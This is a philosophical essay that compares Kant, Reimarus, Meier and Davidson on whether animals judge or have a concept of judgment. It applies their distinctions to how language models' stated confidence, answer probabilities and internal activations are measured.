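# Whether animals and language models have concepts of their own judgments

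## What it is to have a concept of one's own judgment

Telling two things apart, judging that they differ, and thinking about that judgment are three different capacities. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about how many of these capacities animals have. Psychologists later studied the question in the laboratory, and researchers now run related tests on language models.

Suppose someone puts bread and meat in front of a dog, and the dog eats the meat and leaves the bread. Each smell stirs a different urge, and the urges lead to different behavior. This explains the choice without supposing that the dog compared the two foods or came to a conclusion about them. Kant gave this example in 1762 and called what the dog does "physically differentiating" (Browning's translation, in *Meier, Reimarus and Kant on Animal Minds*). The dog would behave the same way if it did draw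 a conclusion, so its preference for meat doesn't show whether it did.

A person who looks at the same two pieces may think that the bread is not the meat. In thinking this, the person relates the two pieces and takes something to be true of them, and can be wrong. If the "meat" is really a crust soaked in gravy, the person has mistaken two pieces of bread for different foods. A dog that goes for the crust because of the gravy may at worst be disappointed by the taste, but it has not made a mistaken judgment.

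A person who has taken two pieces of bread for different foods may then wonder whether they were right. They are now thinking about their judgment and asking whether it is true. Checking the food again doesn't require this kind of thought. Someone who sniffs one piece a second time and now judges that both are bread has changed their mind, but they may have only replaced one judgment about food with another, without thinking about either judgment. An animal or a model that corrects itself can therefore look, from the outside, exactly like one that has recognized that its earlier judgment was wrong.

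### The terms

Here, a *representation* is a state of a creature or system that carries information about something and guides behavior, such as a dog's state when it smells meat. *Discrimination* is responding differently to different things, whether or not one thinks they differ. *Judgment* is taking something to be true, such as that bread differs from meat, and it can be correct or mistaken.

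*Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". It also describes a view on which beliefs are mental representations made up of simpler ones, and count as beliefs because of the causal role they play. Here, a *concept* is an element of thought that applies to many cases and combines with other concepts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists accept this ability to combine as a condition on concepts, called the generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. Roughly, someone who can think that the bread is stale and that the meat is fresh can also think that the meat is stale. Sorting things into categories is not enough for having a concept of them. For example, the Open Encyclopedia notes that English speakers can hear /r/ and /l/ as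 different sounds without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thinking.

A *concept of judgment* allows a thinker to think of judgments in general, including its own, as things that can be true or false. Someone who has it can think that their own judgment about the bread was false, that your judgment about the bread was false, and that their own judgment about the door was false. An internal signal of doubt that works in one task and connects with nothing else would not be a concept of judgment, however accurate it was.

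Having a concept of one's own judgment plausibly requires understanding that a judgment can be false even though whoever makes it takes it to be true. The Open Encyclopedia reports evidence for a similar requirement in the case of division, where a proper grasp includes seeing that repeated division never gets to zero. The requirement for judgment is fairly demanding, and in the literature on animals "concept" often means something weaker. The question there is frequently only whether an animal's responses generalize across a category, or whether it can learn abstract categories such as same and different. A report that pigeons have a "concept of sameness" may be correct in that sense and still leave open whether pigeons judge anything.

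A *metarepresentation* is a representation about another representation. The person's question "was I right?" involves one, because it is about the earlier judgment.

### Two questions

If judging that things differ requires a concept of one's own judging, an animal without that concept makes no judgments at all, however well it tells things apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) explains that the philosopher Donald Davidson defended a claim of this kind about belief. If judging doesn't require the concept, a creature could judge rightly and wrongly all its life without ever thinking that it does so.

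Small children seem to occupy that middle position. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an explicit concept of belief, one a child can put into words, seems to arise only between the ages of three and four. Children say "that's not bread" well before then. This evidence is decent but inconclusive. A child might have some grasp of belief before being able to talk about it, and a follower of Davidson can deny that a toddler's remark expresses a judgment in the full sense.

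The other question is what behavior would show that a creature or machine judges, or that it has a concept of judging. This is hard to answer because one piece of behavior usually has several possible explanations.

Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. On these theories, an animal incapable of metarepresentation has no conscious experience. Other theories set no such condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye's theory implies that most animals are conscious, because they have to evaluate their sense data to act. For language models, the more immediate issue is how far to trust what they report about themselves. When people ask a model how sure it is, the value of its answer as evidence depends on how the model produces it. A self-report shows *privileged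 access* if it reflects information from the system's internal states that an outside observer could not get from the input. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, leaves open whether a model can report more about itself than others can infer from its answers.

### Varying with a state and being about it

Philosophers call a state intentional when it is about something beyond itself. In *What Do Animals See?*, Golob gives the example of the word "Paris", which is more than a set of marks or sounds because it refers to a city. A metarepresentation must refer to another representation, and a thermostat shows why this is harder to establish than it seems.

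In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and, at a set temperature, breaks the circuit that runs the heater. The bend carries information about the temperature and controls the heater, so it represents the temperature in the thin sense defined above. If we add a lamp that lights up whenever the strip trembles close to its contact, the lamp will light up when the room is close to the set temperature. But nothing in the device treats the light as information about the strip rather than about the room, so the lamp gives us no reason to say that the device knows when it is undecided.

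Showing that one internal state depends on another is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the first represents the second, because every effect depends on its immediate cause. The lamp does depend on the strip, since it will come on even in a freezing room if someone holds the strip near the contact with a shaking finger. But the heater depends on the strip too, and nobody would say that the heater's being on is *about* the strip.

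A modern controller might store its sensor's noon reading of 24 degrees alongside a reference thermometer's reading of 19, mark the noon reading as wrong, and give that sensor less weight from then on. This controller has a state that represents the sensor's reading rather than the room. The state could misrepresent the reading, for example by recording 42 when the sensor gave 24. It is therefore a modest metarepresentation, but it falls far short of a concept of judgment, because the mark applies only to one sensor's readings and doesn't combine with anything else.

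Philosophers disagree about what makes a state be about one thing rather than another, and their disagreement affects what we should say about the lamp. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one theory, which it credits to Ruth Millikan, on which a representation refers to whatever stabilized the pattern of acting on it. If engineers kept the lamp in the design because it helped them find worn strips, that theory gives some reason to think the light is about the strip after all. A conclusion about what an animal's or a model's internal signal represents can likewise depend on the signal's history, which an experiment on its present behavior may not reveal.

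### First-order and second-order accounts

Suppose someone puts a gravy-soaked crust and a piece of real meat in front of a dog. The dog hesitates, then walks to the kitchen door, where it can always get a small biscuit. Did it leave because it was unsure?

A *first-order account* explains behavior using only representations of the world or the task. On such an account, the two smells attracted the dog about equally, each interfered with the other, and the steady attraction of the biscuit won. A *second-order account* adds a process that evaluates or represents the first-order ones. On this account, something in the dog assesses how well it is telling the two foods apart, finds the result poor, and sends it to the door. Psychologists use *metacognition* for the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes, and they dispute whether it requires metarepresentation. The definition of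 a second-order account says "evaluates or represents" to allow for both views, since a process could score the reliability of the dog's sense of smell and act on the score without representing anything as a judgment that might be false. Even clear evidence for a second-order account would therefore not show that the dog has a concept of judgment.

The debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see suggests that the first-order account should not be preferred by default just because it seems simpler. In several experiments, chimpanzees used information about what a competitor could see when deciding whether to go for a reward. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call held that the simplest explanation is that chimpanzees understand seeing, since the alternative needs a separately learned rule for every kind of situation. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had already argued that behavior-reading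 alone assumes less, because anyone who reads minds must first read behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both sides claimed simplicity but meant different things by it. An experiment is more likely to decide between two accounts if it tests a situation where they predict different behavior.

### What counts as a language model's judgment

A language model takes in text and puts out probabilities for what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Layer after layer of computation reworks these lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. At the last position, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes, a fixed matrix transforms the final list into a score for each token that could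 come next. The model converts the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many models write out reasoning in words before the answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, becomes part of the input for every later token.

A language model's chain of thought may well contain the sentence "wait, I got that wrong", which is grammatically a thought about a judgment. But models learn from a lot of human writing in which such sentences are common, so the words alone are weak evidence. They would be stronger evidence from a dog, which hasn't learned from that writing. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If that is right, a test that works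 well for animals or infants may mean less when a model passes it.

Experiments also need something to stand in for the model's judgment. Ask a model whether a slice of rye and a slice of ham are the same kind of food. The obvious candidate is its stated answer, "no". Another is the probability that it gave to that answer, which is a matter of degree and may be 0.95 or 0.55 behind the same "no". For answers longer than one token, researchers have to choose how to combine the probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses the mean over the tokens that the model produced:

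$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $T$ is the number of tokens. Other studies multiply the probabilities, or multiply them and correct for length, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists. The choice is not trivial. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is 0.65, the product is 0.36, and the length-corrected product (here the square root) is 0.6. A low figure also need not mean doubt about the food, since the model may have divided its probability between "no" and "they are different".

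The remaining candidate is an internal state. Researchers often look for one with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they fit to the activations to see whether it can recover, say, which answer is correct. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a model's judgment as two steps, in which the model first encodes the text in its internal representation and then reads that representation out into an answer. A wrong answer can come from either step. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, but a representation as defined here must also guide what the system does. To show that, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the behavior changes.

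One of these three candidates can change while another stays the same. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that a judgment can stay readable in the activations even when the model's verdict changes. Anyone who claims that a model "judged" something therefore has to specify which of the three the experimenter measured.

Another measure is to ask the model how confident it is. This differs in kind from answer probability because the reply is at least nominally about the model's own answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found across 30 models that stated confidence often disagrees with answer probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) treats stated confidence as a sign of how ready the model is to commit to its answer, while *Causal Evidence that Language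 Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that stated confidence and answer probability are both partial readouts of a richer internal state.

The two kinds of account that applied to the hesitating dog also apply to a language model, and an experimenter can test them by altering the model's internal activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes a first-order account, on which stated confidence is a readout of the same token probabilities that produced the answer. If that is right, altering the activations at the position just before the answer should also shift the stated confidence. On the second-order account, the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question, so the stated confidence should depend on activations that arise after the answer. This evaluation would still not amount to a concept of judgment if it could apply only to the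 model's latest answer and affected only the number the model reports.

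## How Reimarus and Kant separated judging from telling apart

Kant's example of a dog with bread and meat comes from a dispute about animal minds that had been running in Germany for over a decade. Georg Friedrich Meier, in *Versuch eines neuen Lehrgebäudes von den Seelen der Thiere* (1749, also cited as 1750), credited some animals with concepts and simple judgments. Hermann Samuel Reimarus, in *Allgemeine Betrachtungen über die Triebe der Thiere, hauptsächlich über ihre Kunsttriebe* (1760), a widely read book on animal drives, argued that Meier had misunderstood what judging requires. Kant joined the dispute two years later, in the closing pages of a short treatise on logic. Browning, who translated the passages from Meier and Reimarus, reads Kant's remarks as a contribution to their argument.

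None of the three agreed with Descartes that animals were machines. Descartes had offered animals' lack of speech as evidence that they have no souls. German philosophers who followed Leibniz and Christian Wolff held that every living thing has an immaterial soul with its own representations. Kant agreed that animals have representations. Naragon, in *Kant on Descartes and the Brutes*, quotes a footnote of 1790 in which Kant argues by analogy that because animals produce effects like ours, they too must act on representations. Kant meant something mental by "representation", so a thermostat would have none.

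These writers ranked representations by clarity. The lowest are obscure representations, which people are not conscious of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* explains that a clear representation lets someone tell one face from another, and a distinct one also lets them tell apart the parts of a face. Kant liked to use the Milky Way as an example. The naked eye gives us a clear representation of a band of light, but only obscure representations of the single stars until a telescope separates them. The writers disagreed about how far up this scale animals get and what it takes to move up it.

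### Meier's dog and cow

Meier defined consciousness as the activity of making representations clearer and telling them apart. On that definition, any animal that tells things apart is conscious to some degree. He distinguished four degrees of understanding. Someone who looks out over a valley without attending to anything in particular has the lowest. Someone who compares parts of the scene has the next, and Meier thought that some animals reach this degree. His dog could tell him from a stranger and his face from his hand. It also moved joyfully whenever he looked at it, so he concluded that it noticed the direction of his eyes. He thought that only people reach the two highest degrees, which involve abstraction.

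On this view, animals have concepts, but only of individual things, such as "this deer" or "this door". Meier thought these were enough for singular judgments, such as "this food tastes good". His best-known case is a cow that had watched someone open the door to the feed. She tried to lift the bolt with her horn and became so good at it that people had to find another way to lock the door. Meier inferred that she could tell bolt, door and feed apart and understood how one led to the next.

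The story doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The cow improved with practice, and moving the bolt led to food, so she would have repeated the successful attempts whether or not she judged anything about the bolt. Meier's animal concepts are also very limited, since a dog whose only concept is "this deer" can't use it to think about the next deer. Meier and an opponent could therefore agree about everything the dog does and still disagree about whether telling things apart is already a kind of judging.

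### Reimarus's reply

Reimarus accepted that consciously telling things apart requires concepts. He denied that animals have any, because he thought that even the simplest recognition of a difference depends on a good deal of mental work that people do in infancy and then forget. His rebuttal has 24 numbered points. In a shorter form, following Browning's account, it runs:

1. To reflect is to compare one separate representation with another.
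2. Representations come to us in a confused mass. To get a separate one, a thinker has to direct its attention to that one, at will, and away from the rest.
3. Comparing takes time. The thinker singles out one representation and then another, and by then the first is a memory. To relate the two, the thinker has to separate the past from the present.
4. A creature that can't do this has no insight into how things resemble each other or differ.
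5. Resemblance and difference are abstract relations. To grasp them, a thinker needs abstraction and a word or other sign for the relation.
6. Only then can the thinker distinguish itself from things, and its thoughts from the things they are about.
7. To judge something about an object, the thinker needs general concepts. A color, a shape and a movement that appear together are only several things at once until someone thinks of them as properties of one object.
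8. Animals have no power to compare separate representations, so they have no insight into resemblance or difference and make no judgments.

Most of the argument concerns what human judgment involves. The last step is about animals, and Reimarus supports it with a rival explanation of what they do. He held that the Creator had given each species innate drives, which link certain representations to certain actions. People sometimes act this way too, as when someone hears a gunshot close by and ducks before thinking about it. He thought that an animal's experience is confused but very lively, and that parts of it set off the right behavior. The animal can then "act as if" it had separated and compared its representations.

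Meier's cow is a harder case for this explanation than a bird building its nest, since no species has an innate drive to lift bolts. Reimarus answered that in animals a confused mixture of past and present has the same effects that memory and reflection have in us. The cow's earlier successes would affect how the bolt now appears to her, without her recalling them as past. That is possible, but almost no evidence could count against the theory, because Reimarus can attribute anything an animal learns to do to a confused mixture.

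Reimarus did offer some evidence that telling things apart is harder than it seems. The English surgeon William Cheselden operated on a patient who then saw for the first time, and according to Reimarus the patient could not make out the different bodies in a painting until eight weeks later. Reimarus concluded that we have to learn even the discriminations that Meier allowed to dogs. The case supports this conclusion for pictures, but it is weak support for the claim that abstract concepts come first. The patient could talk, so he already had words, memories and the thought of himself as distinct from other things, yet he still couldn't make sense of the painting. He gained practice in seeing during those eight weeks. Reimarus could answer that the patient had to apply his old concepts to new material by attending and comparing, but nothing in the case shows that he learned in this way rather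 than through exposure alone.

The sign in Reimarus's argument need not be a word. He also wrote "other sign", so a gesture or a private mental symbol might do. He wanted some kind of sign because a thinker can see the brown of a loaf, but the difference between a loaf and a ham is not another visible thing beside them. A sign gives the thinker a way to keep that difference in mind. Experimenters later tested whether animals can respond to such relations at all.

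### Kant's ox

Kant's *Die falsche Spitzfindigkeit der vier syllogistischen Figuren* (*The False Subtlety of the Four Syllogistic Figures*, 1762) is mostly about the forms of valid inference, but it opens by defining judgment as comparing something, as a mark, with a thing. The thing is the subject, the mark is the predicate, and the word "is" expresses the comparison. In one of Kant's examples, "a spirit is not composite", the thinker compares being composite with a spirit and finds that they conflict.

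At the end of the treatise, Kant responds to a learned man whom he doesn't name but who is clearly Meier. Meier would say that an ox with a clear representation of its stall's door has a distinct concept of the stall, because it picks out one of the stall's features. Kant replies that the ox would also have to recognize the door as a mark of the stall, by judging that this door belongs to this stall. He thought that no animal could do that.

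A person can also distinguish things the way the ox does. Someone who walks home deep in thought may turn at the red mailbox every evening without thinking about the mailbox, even though they might miss the turning if it vanished. If a visitor then asks for directions and they say that the street is the one with the red mailbox, they are treating the mailbox as a mark of the street for the first time. Kant seems to have had such cases in mind, since he compared the way animals distinguish things with what people do when absorbed in thought, according to notes that his student Herder took at his lectures in the early 1760s.

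The absent-minded walker, the ox and the dog all differentiate physically, meaning that different representations drive them to different actions. To differentiate logically is to recognize that a thing A is not B, which always results in a negative judgment. In a footnote that Naragon quotes, Kant warns that differences in animals' actions show that their desires differ, but not that the animals first recognized an agreement or conflict between their sensations.

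This warning is sound whatever one thinks about the minds of oxen. But it shows only that such behavior leaves open whether animals judge, whereas Kant held that they do not. He argues in lecture notes from the late 1770s, also in Naragon's collection, that the senses and the mechanics of the body are enough to explain everything animals do, and that a philosopher should not add further principles without cause. Yet he had resisted the same kind of appeal to simplicity when Descartes used it to deny that animals have representations. He relied then on the analogy between animal behavior and ours, and he gave no clear rule for when an analogy should outweigh a simpler explanation. His distinction between two ways of differentiating is therefore better supported than his view about which creatures are capable of which.

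#### Inner sense

Kant thought that inner sense, the capacity to make one's own representations objects of one's thought, makes judgment possible. This is a capacity for metarepresentation. In Herder's notes, too, a thinker makes its own representation the object of another representation, and this makes judgments and distinct concepts possible. According to Naragon, several other things that Kant denied animals also depend on this capacity. On this account, an animal has desires but no desires about them, and it feels pain but can't be unhappy because it isn't distressed at being in pain.

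Someone can have inner sense without having a concept of judgment. They might notice that they are picturing a door, and think about that picture, without any idea that a judgment about the door could be true or false. So even if Kant was right that every judgment involves inner sense, it wouldn't follow that everyone who judges has a concept of judging.

Kant took much of this from Reimarus, including the drives, the importance of voluntary attention and the view that people and animals differ in kind rather than in degree. The main difference Browning finds is that Meier and Reimarus thought of the higher mental powers as powers to clarify and separate representations, while Kant thought of them all as forms of the power to judge. Reimarus lists judgment about an object late, after attention, comparison and the use of signs, whereas Kant puts it first. For Kant, to be aware that two things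 differ is already to judge that one is not the other, so a creature that couldn't judge would not have even a hazy awareness of any difference. This goes further than Reimarus, who allowed animals a confused and lively consciousness.

### What Kant left to animals

Modern scholars agree that Kant denied that animals can judge, but they disagree about which mental capacities he thought animals do have. This disagreement matters here because it concerns whether a creature could be aware of the world in any detail without being able to think about its own representations.

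Karl Ameriks, Lucy Allais, Sacha Golob, Colin McLear and others hold that, for Kant, animals are clearly aware of particular things. Ameriks takes physical differentiation to mean that different conscious representations prompt different behavior. On Golob's account, a gazelle sees lions at various distances and can track the one getting closer, and the ox sees the door but doesn't see it as a door. On this reading, when Kant says animals lack inner sense, he means only that they aren't aware of themselves.

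The best evidence for this reading comes from later texts. In the *Logic*, which Kant's student Jäsche edited and published in 1800, Kant ranks degrees of cognition. The third is being acquainted with something, which includes representing it as the same as or different from other things. The fourth, which he calls cognizing, is being acquainted with something consciously. He says that animals are acquainted with objects but don't cognize them. In a 1789 letter to his former student Marcus Herz, Kant imagines himself as an animal whose representations follow one another by association and affect what it feels and wants. He allows that he might be conscious of each representation while unaware of his own existence.

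McLear, in *Animals and Objectivity*, considers the worry about this reading that an animal's sensations may only change as its surroundings change, without presenting those surroundings to it. He borrows Gareth Evans's contrast between "Warm now" as a mere response to one's own sensations and "now it's warm" as a remark about the world. McLear thinks Kant can allow that animals' states present the world in some way, and he argues for this by separating several senses of "objective". A state may be objective because it can be accurate or inaccurate. In a far more demanding sense, it is objective only if its owner can also say what condition it has to meet and know that it meets it. On Kant's view, animals can't have states that are objective in the demanding sense, but this doesn't settle whether they can have states of the simpler kind. McLear admits his account is partly speculative, since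 Kant never discussed animal cognition systematically.

Hein van den Berg, John Callanan, Naomi Fisher and Heather Fieldhouse think that Kant allowed animals only confused awareness. They rely on a passage in Herder's notes where oxen distinguish things practically, through mere sensation, without recognition or judgment. Van den Berg considers Kant's position almost the same as Reimarus's, and he illustrates it with a dog that meets two people and two cats. Each of them gives the dog a bundle of impressions:

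| | Impressions |
|---|---|
| First person | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Second person | G, H, C, D, E, I |
| First cat | J, K, C, L, M, N |
| Second cat | O, P, C, L, M, Q |

The two people share three impressions (C, D and E), and so do the two cats (C, L and M), but any person and any cat share only C. A dog that responded alike to bundles with a large overlap would treat people one way and cats another, without having to pick out any of the shared impressions or notice that they were shared.

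Patrick Leland holds that Kant's animals have no conscious representations, as Norman Kemp Smith and Jonathan Bennett had held before him. Browning defends the same reading of Kant's views in the early 1760s. The reading's great advantage is that Kant often says this himself. In lectures of 1775 he called consciousness the main and nearly the only difference between animals and people, and according to student notes from the winter of 1792, he said that animals lack it entirely. Leland takes physical differentiation to be a set of dispositions to respond reliably in different ways, which requires no awareness. Browning adds that Kant never speaks of a confused consciousness in animals, although Reimarus and Baumgarten, whose textbook Kant taught from, both do.

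Browning also argues against Golob that Kant can't have believed animals are clearly aware of things and act on that awareness, because Meier had claimed this and Kant was criticizing Meier. The argument isn't conclusive, because Kant could have accepted that the ox sees the door clearly and rejected only the further claim that it therefore has a distinct concept of the stall. His reply fits that possibility well, since it depends on the difference between clearly representing a mark and recognizing it as a mark. Kant's silence about confused consciousness is suggestive, but one would not expect a full theory of animal experience in a closing remark about syllogisms.

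The lecture notes can't settle the matter either. Browning warns that Herder's notes are fragmentary. Naragon quotes a passage from them in which the dog's moving, seizing and crying are supposed to show that animals are "thinking beings", a claim Kant makes nowhere else. Naragon suspects the passage is polemic, or even Herder's own opinion.

Naragon's explanation of the conflict seems the most plausible. Kant used the German word for consciousness, *Bewusstsein*, inconsistently, sometimes for awareness of a thing and sometimes for having a representation of one's own representation. The ranking in the *Logic* shows this inconsistency, since consciousness appears at the second degree, below the acquaintance that animals have, and again at the fourth, which they don't reach. If Kant's flat denials of animal consciousness concern the ability to represent one's representations, they are compatible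 with the letter to Herz. This reading doesn't remove every difficulty, and Browning may still be right about 1762 alone. But the distinction between physical and logical differentiation holds on all the readings.

Leland and Browning disagree about what Kant meant by "inner sense" in 1762. Leland thinks it can't mean self-consciousness, because that would implausibly make every judgment a self-conscious act. Someone who judges that the bread is stale is usually thinking about the bread, not about themselves. Browning replies that the self-consciousness is tacit. On this view, infants learn to separate themselves from what they represent, and habit makes this automatic, so people don't have to think explicitly of themselves each time they judge.

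### Does comparing require thinking about representations?

Kant and Reimarus both argue that if a thinker compares its representations, it must be able to treat them as objects of attention or thought. One can test this inference without settling who is right about Kant or what either philosopher meant by consciousness.

Van den Berg's dog suggests that an animal can compare representations without thinking about them. Suppose some process in the dog counts the impressions that two bundles share. It takes two representations as input, and its output carries information about how alike two animals are, but nothing in it represents the bundles as bundles. People compare things in the same way. Someone who lays two ropes side by side to see which is longer uses a representation of each but thinks only about the ropes. Reimarus's opening step is plausible if "comparing representations" means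 carrying out an operation on them, but the conclusion that a thinker needs to treat its own memories as memories requires it to mean having a thought about them.

Kant's definition of judgment counts against him here. A thinker who judges that "a spirit is not composite" compares a mark with a thing. The judgment is about spirits, and the thinker can make it without mentioning the representation of a spirit.

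There is also a threat of regress. If a thinker must represent two representations before comparing them, the thinker then has two further representations to relate to each other. If relating them is another comparison, it will need yet another pair, and so on without end. So at some level, a process must be able to take two representations as input without the thinker representing them. Kant and Reimarus then need to explain why this couldn't happen at the lowest level, with the bread and the meat.

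Reimarus might argue that the creature must tell past from present, because one of the two representations is already a memory and the creature would otherwise confuse them. But keeping two things apart doesn't require thinking about the difference between them. A security light that switches on when the scene changes has to keep a trace of the previous scene separate from the current one. Its wiring does this, and the light has no notion of the past. Reimarus's account of infancy faces a related problem. If an infant must separate past from present before it can make any other comparison, it must make that first separation without being able to compare anything. He could say that attention does this, but then attention could also separate the bread from the meat.

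The better defense of Kant concerns judging rather than comparing. A process that counts shared impressions may send the dog one way or another, but it isn't obvious that the dog thereby takes anything to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relevant example from the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Someone who often picks up a stone may come to associate holding it with a feeling of weight, which only connects two of their own states. When they judge that the stone is heavy, they claim something about the stone that doesn't depend on what they happen to feel. To make that claim, they seem to need some grasp of the difference between how the stone is and how it affects them, which is close to what Reimarus says about distinguishing thoughts from things.

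Kant's later remarks about the unity of thought support part of this defense. He says that if several people each think one word of a verse, nobody has thought the verse. Similarly, a creature could have one representation of bread and another of meat without having any thought that contains both. Using both representations as input to some process is therefore not enough for judging that bread and meat differ. The creature also needs a single state that represents the bread as different from the meat. But that state would be about food, and the verse example gives no reason to think the creature must also represent the state itself.

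Suppose a dog does have such a unified state. It sees a scarecrow in its master's coat and wags its tail, then comes closer, sniffs and stops wagging. This behavior fits two descriptions. Someone who thinks that judging needs no metarepresentation will say that the dog took the scarecrow for its master, was wrong, and corrected itself by finding out more about the scarecrow. Its first state was inaccurate, which on McLear's distinction doesn't require the dog to have any idea what accuracy is. A defender of Kant will say that one state replaced another, and that "wrong" is our word for the first state, since the dog never rejected it as false.

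The argument from comparison therefore fails to show that judging requires thought about one's own representations. The argument from error is still open. It depends on whether a creature can be mistaken, in the way a judgment is mistaken, without understanding that it might be wrong. Donald Davidson argued against animal belief on this point two centuries later.

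## Later arguments on whether thought about one's own judgments needs language

Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975), and again in *Rational Animals* (1982), that a creature can believe something only if it understands that a belief can be false, and that it can understand this only if it has language. Both essays are about *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. Someone who believes that the cat is up the tree takes this to be true, so Davidson's argument about belief applies to judgment too.

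### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat toward an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It paws at the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching could rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson added that the oak was also the oldest tree in sight, and asked whether the dog thought the cat had gone up the oldest tree in sight. A person might believe that the cat went up the oak without believing this, and we could ask them. Davidson couldn't make sense of the question for the dog. He also doubted that the dog could think of the oak as a tree at all, because that seems to require general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. He thought there was no fixed list of these beliefs, but that a creature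 with hardly any of them wouldn't be thinking about trees.

Davidson himself says these points suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects that they don't show that thought needs language at all, because something other than language might also support fine distinctions between thoughts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking takes place in an inner code, and a dog could have such a code without speaking or understanding speech. The dog might then think of the oak in a quite definite way that no English phrase matches.

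Davidson accepted that we often explain what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, and that we have no better general method. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles could explain a missile's path in the same way, by supposing it wanted to destroy an airplane. The explanation would work but be wrong, because the desire belonged to the missile's designers. Davidson therefore needed to identify something that thought requires and only language provides.

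### The argument from surprise

He thought this was the concept of belief. His argument, which he admitted could be challenged at several points, runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs must be able to be surprised when it turns out to be wrong.
3. To be surprised in this way, it must come to believe that its earlier belief was false. This takes a concept of belief.
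4. To have a concept of belief, it must have the idea of an objective truth that doesn't depend on what it believes.
5. It can get this idea only by communicating with others in language.
6. So a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

Davidson's example of surprise is a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. If he only stopped believing the coin was there, he would have changed his mind without being surprised. To be surprised, he has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes. Davidson distinguished this from being startled, which doesn't require any beliefs. He denied that people think about their beliefs whenever they have them. But he claimed that having any beliefs requires having many, and that nobody could have that many without sometimes being surprised in this way.

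Donald Weiss invented a case to show that a creature without language could reflect on its beliefs. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches alone on Earth. He heats a piece of metal but can't hammer it into shape. He tries again, paces about, then sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had reflective thoughts. But on Davidson's view, Arthur lacks what he would need to be surprised, because he has never met another creature. The disagreement is therefore about whether the idea of error depends on other people.

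#### Can a creature correct itself without a concept of belief?

The usual objection to Davidson is that a creature can have beliefs, and correct them, without ever thinking of them as beliefs. The dog that wags its tail at a scarecrow in its master's coat and then stops wagging seems to do this. A simple rule for learning shows how such a correction could work. In simplified form, the rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 is:

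$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

Here $V$ is how strongly an animal expects food, $r$ is 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the animal learns. A dog that expects a biscuit in a certain box with strength 0.8, and learns at a rate of 0.5, will expect one with strength 0.4 after finding the box empty. Psychologists call $r - V_{\text{old}}$ the prediction error. It changes the dog's expectation and might also make the dog stop and stare, but it doesn't represent the expectation as false.

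Davidson could reply that the rule describes an expectation too simple to be a belief. Young children are better evidence against him, because they can tell us what they think. In an experiment by Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988), children saw a candy box, said that it contained candy and then found pencils inside. When asked what they had first thought was in the box, many three-year-olds answered "pencils". They had corrected a mistake without seeming to recognize that they had made one. The children may have misunderstood the question, but if we take their answers at face value, they could judge and change their minds before they could think of their own past judgments as false.

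Roskies argues that even surprise doesn't need language, using evidence from younger children. In Karen Wynn's experiments, five-month-old infants saw someone put a toy behind a screen and then add another. The screen dropped to show either two toys or only one, and the infants looked longer when there was only one. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies takes this longer looking to be surprise at a mismatch between the world and one's representation of it.

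But the infants may only have been startled, in Davidson's sense. Roskies suggests that an infant could compare a mental image of two toys with the scene in front of it and trust its eyes over the image. That comparison, like a dog's count of shared impressions, needn't involve any thought about the representations. So Wynn's results don't show that infants have the kind of surprise Davidson described. They are still a problem for him, because if this weaker reaction is enough to reveal and correct errors, it is unclear why a creature with beliefs should need the stronger one.

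Roskies also finds that the argument depends on a shift in what "concept of belief" means. In a demanding sense, someone has the concept only if they can attribute false beliefs to others. Children talk about what they want and think well before they can do this, so belief doesn't seem to require the concept in this sense. In a weaker sense, someone has the concept if they grasp that the world can differ from how they take it to be. Every believer more plausibly has the concept in this sense, but then there is little reason to think it requires language. The argument seems convincing only if we use the weaker sense when Davidson says that belief requires the concept, and the demanding sense when he says that the concept requires language.

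#### Does the idea of error depend on other people?

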